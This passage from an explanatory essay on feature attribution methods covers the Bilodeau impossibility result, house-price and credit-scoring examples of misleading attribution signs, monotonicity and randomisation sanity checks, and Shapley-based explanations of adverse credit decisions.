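- The method is *complete*, which is another name for efficient, so the attributions add up to the difference in the predictions. It is also *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
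- The reference, or at least some of the references, lies outside the small range.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes models that behave as supposed inside the range and bend freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

Let the *sensitivity* of the user's rule be its chance of recognising a falling output, and its *specificity* the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

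$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than a coin.

The reason is easy to see with two models that price a house by floor area alone:

| Floor area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 sq ft (reference) | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,900 sq ft | 360,000 | 390,000 |
| 2,000 sq ft (explicand) | 380,000 | 380,000 |
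| 2,100 sq ft | 400,000 | 370,000 |

Completeness forces the attribution of floor area to be +80,000 dollars in both models. An owner can't tell from that number whether a small extension would raise the predicted price, since it would raise the price in model A and lower it in model B.

An attribution of zero can also mislead. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. One version of the model outputs −5 for (0, 0), 3 for (0, 1), and 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). When the input (1, 1) is compared with all four inputs, weighted equally, the first feature gets an attribution of 0 and the second gets 1. But changing the first feature would raise the output from 1 to 3, while changing the second would have no effect.

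### How often does the sign mislead?

The theorem is about the worst case, and a user might hope that such models are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a simple family, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, in which *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at *x* = 1 the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of these models. That figure needs references that average zero, although the statement of the result leaves this condition out. For *n* = 2, the share depends heavily on the reference:

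| Reference | Models in which the sign is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and −0.8, equally weighted | 31% |
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

With a single close reference, the attribution mostly reflects the slope near the explicand, so the errors nearly disappear. The main theorem also doesn't apply if the reference lies inside the range the user cares about. This is a reason, independent of the house-price heatmap, to prefer similar references, but the result is only for smooth functions of one feature.

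Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, within 10% of the feature's range. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The model's gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

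I think these experiments make SHAP look worse than it should. Under the rule they used, a large positive attribution meant that raising the feature would raise the output. But if a house is smaller than its reference, its floor area gets a negative attribution under a monotone model, even though more area would raise the price. If half the houses were below the reference, the rule would be no better than guessing, even for a linear model. Dividing the attribution by the difference in the feature, as Xu and colleagues do, would remove the problem. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, which fits this explanation, since no feature can then be below its reference.

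This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule, including one that uses the difference. The theorem rules out inferring the learned effect from an attribution when the model could be almost anything. With the monotonicity criterion, we instead start from a known effect and check whether the attribution agrees with it. If a bank has constrained its model so that late payments never lower the predicted risk, the class of possible models no longer includes any in which they do, so the theorem's third condition doesn't hold.

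If an exact pairwise attribution has the wrong sign, the model must respond wrongly at at least one input that the calculation uses, but the attribution doesn't show which.

### Why not test the model directly?

To learn whether a model is monotone, we can change one feature, keep the others fixed and see how the prediction changes. This avoids the choice of reference and the averaging that hid the fault in Chen's network. It can also take much less computation. The house-price study altered the floor area of 500 houses ten times each, which needed about 5,500 predictions, whereas an exact Shapley explanation of a single house with 20 features needs over a million.

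For the same reason, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They prove that enough random queries can show whether a model uses a feature at all, with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, provided there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. In their example, about 20,000 queries would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

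Direct tests also have limits. They find violations only among the houses and changes tested. If none of 500 randomly chosen houses loses value when it gains 50 square feet, the true share of houses that would is probably below 0.6%, but this doesn't show what would happen with an extra 500 square feet. Large changes to one feature also create unrealistic houses, just as hybrids do.

The main argument for testing attributions is that people such as loan applicants and home sellers see the explanation, not the model's response curve. Testing only the model would miss cases where the model is monotone but its conditional attributions can still point the wrong way.

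The two tests work best in sequence. If the model passes a direct test at the inputs that the explanation uses, a wrong attribution must come from the method or its estimates. The direct test needn't take much extra computation, because a program that estimates Shapley values by switching features in random orders already computes the price change at every switch. It could also report how many of these changes went the wrong way.

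### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a different check, for whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They applied it to methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the explanations before and after. In the other, they compared the trained network's explanations with those for a second network trained on shuffled labels, which could memorise its training images but do no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that barely changes in either test can't be describing what the network learned.

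The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed because its attributions hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. The outlines look like a sensible explanation because the objects usually matter to the prediction.

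Ranking pixels by the absolute size of their Integrated Gradients attributions gave similar rankings before and after randomisation. When the signs were kept, the similarity vanished almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An attribution is the pixel's difference from the reference multiplied by an average slope, so its size depends partly on the picture itself, while its sign depends on the slope that the network learned. This supports checking signs, as the monotonicity test does.

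*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Random noise gets an excellent score because two unrelated sets of random numbers have almost nothing in common, but a good explanation should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant however the upper layers change. In one network, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

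Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but not which of two passing methods is better. Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions, but noise would also produce low similarity.

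The two tests catch opposite kinds of useless program:

| What the program reports | Monotonicity test | Randomisation check |
|---|---|---|
| The difference in each feature, without running the model | Passes | Fails |
| Random numbers | Fails | Passes |

We could also combine them by training a second forest on the King County sales with the prices shuffled among the houses. Area would no longer have a real effect on price, so about half of the nonzero attributions should have the expected sign. If a method still scored much higher, the method or the scoring rule would be producing the expected signs. The score on the shuffled prices would show how much of the reported rate arises without a real effect.

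### Reasons for refusing credit

Wrong directions in attributions do the most harm in lending. A US lender that refuses an application must give clear reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, as *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes. Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, propose explaining refusals with Shapley values, using a single accepted applicant profile as the reference.

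One test of this used simulated records of 50,000 card customers with ten features. A neural network was constrained to be monotone in six of the features, such as late payments and recent credit inquiries. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. On new customers, the constrained network scored 0.797 on a standard measure of how well it ranks risky customers above safe ones, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network.

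The reference profile had a predicted default risk of 1.6%, and the bank in the example refuses anyone above 25%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. On the log-odds scale that the network uses, this is 3.24 higher than the reference:

| Feature | Attribution | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 1.93 | 59.5% |
| Three credit inquiries in the past 12 months | 1.01 | 31.2% |
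| Four card inquiries in the past 24 months | 0.19 | 5.7% |
| Average card balance | 0.11 | 3.5% |
| All other features | 0.01 | 0.2% |

Here both the model and the method have guarantees, and with ten features the exact calculation takes only 1,024 predictions. A negative attribution for extra inquiries would therefore mean a bug in the software. Another refused applicant got a negative attribution for a high total balance, but nobody had constrained the effect of total balance, so that isn't a failure.

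The constraint also keeps impossible hybrids from giving an attribution the wrong sign. That second applicant had fallen behind on two accounts in the past six months and on four in the past twelve. The calculation includes hybrids with two such accounts in the past six months and none in the past twelve. A constrained network is monotone even for these hybrids, though they may still distort the attribution's size. Nair and colleagues suggest switching closely related features together, which avoids such hybrids.

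Without the constraint, a lender's model may lower the predicted risk when an applicant has another late payment, as Chen's network did. If two applicants differed only in that payment, the bank could then refuse the one with the better record. The Shapley explanation would still count late payments against both applicants, so neither they nor the bank would learn of the fault from it. Nair and colleagues argue that all credit models should be monotone where experts expect it, and their case seems strong because the constraint reduced accuracy so little.

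The first applicant can't tell what to do next even from a correct attribution. Their log-odds would have to fall by 0.22 to bring the risk under 25%. If each of the three recent inquiries counts equally, having one fewer would lower the log-odds by about 0.34 and the risk to about 23%. This is only a guess from the attribution, but the bank could check it by running the model once with two inquiries instead of three.

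It would also be an answer about the model, not the applicant. Someone who stops applying for cards will get a lower predicted risk, but may be no better able to repay. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions capture correlations, not causes, and Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution becomes causal only under assumptions, which researchers rarely state, about how the data arose. Even if a forest is monotone in the number of bathrooms and its attributions always have the right sign, an owner who adds a bathroom may find that buyers were paying for something else that houses with more bathrooms tend to have.
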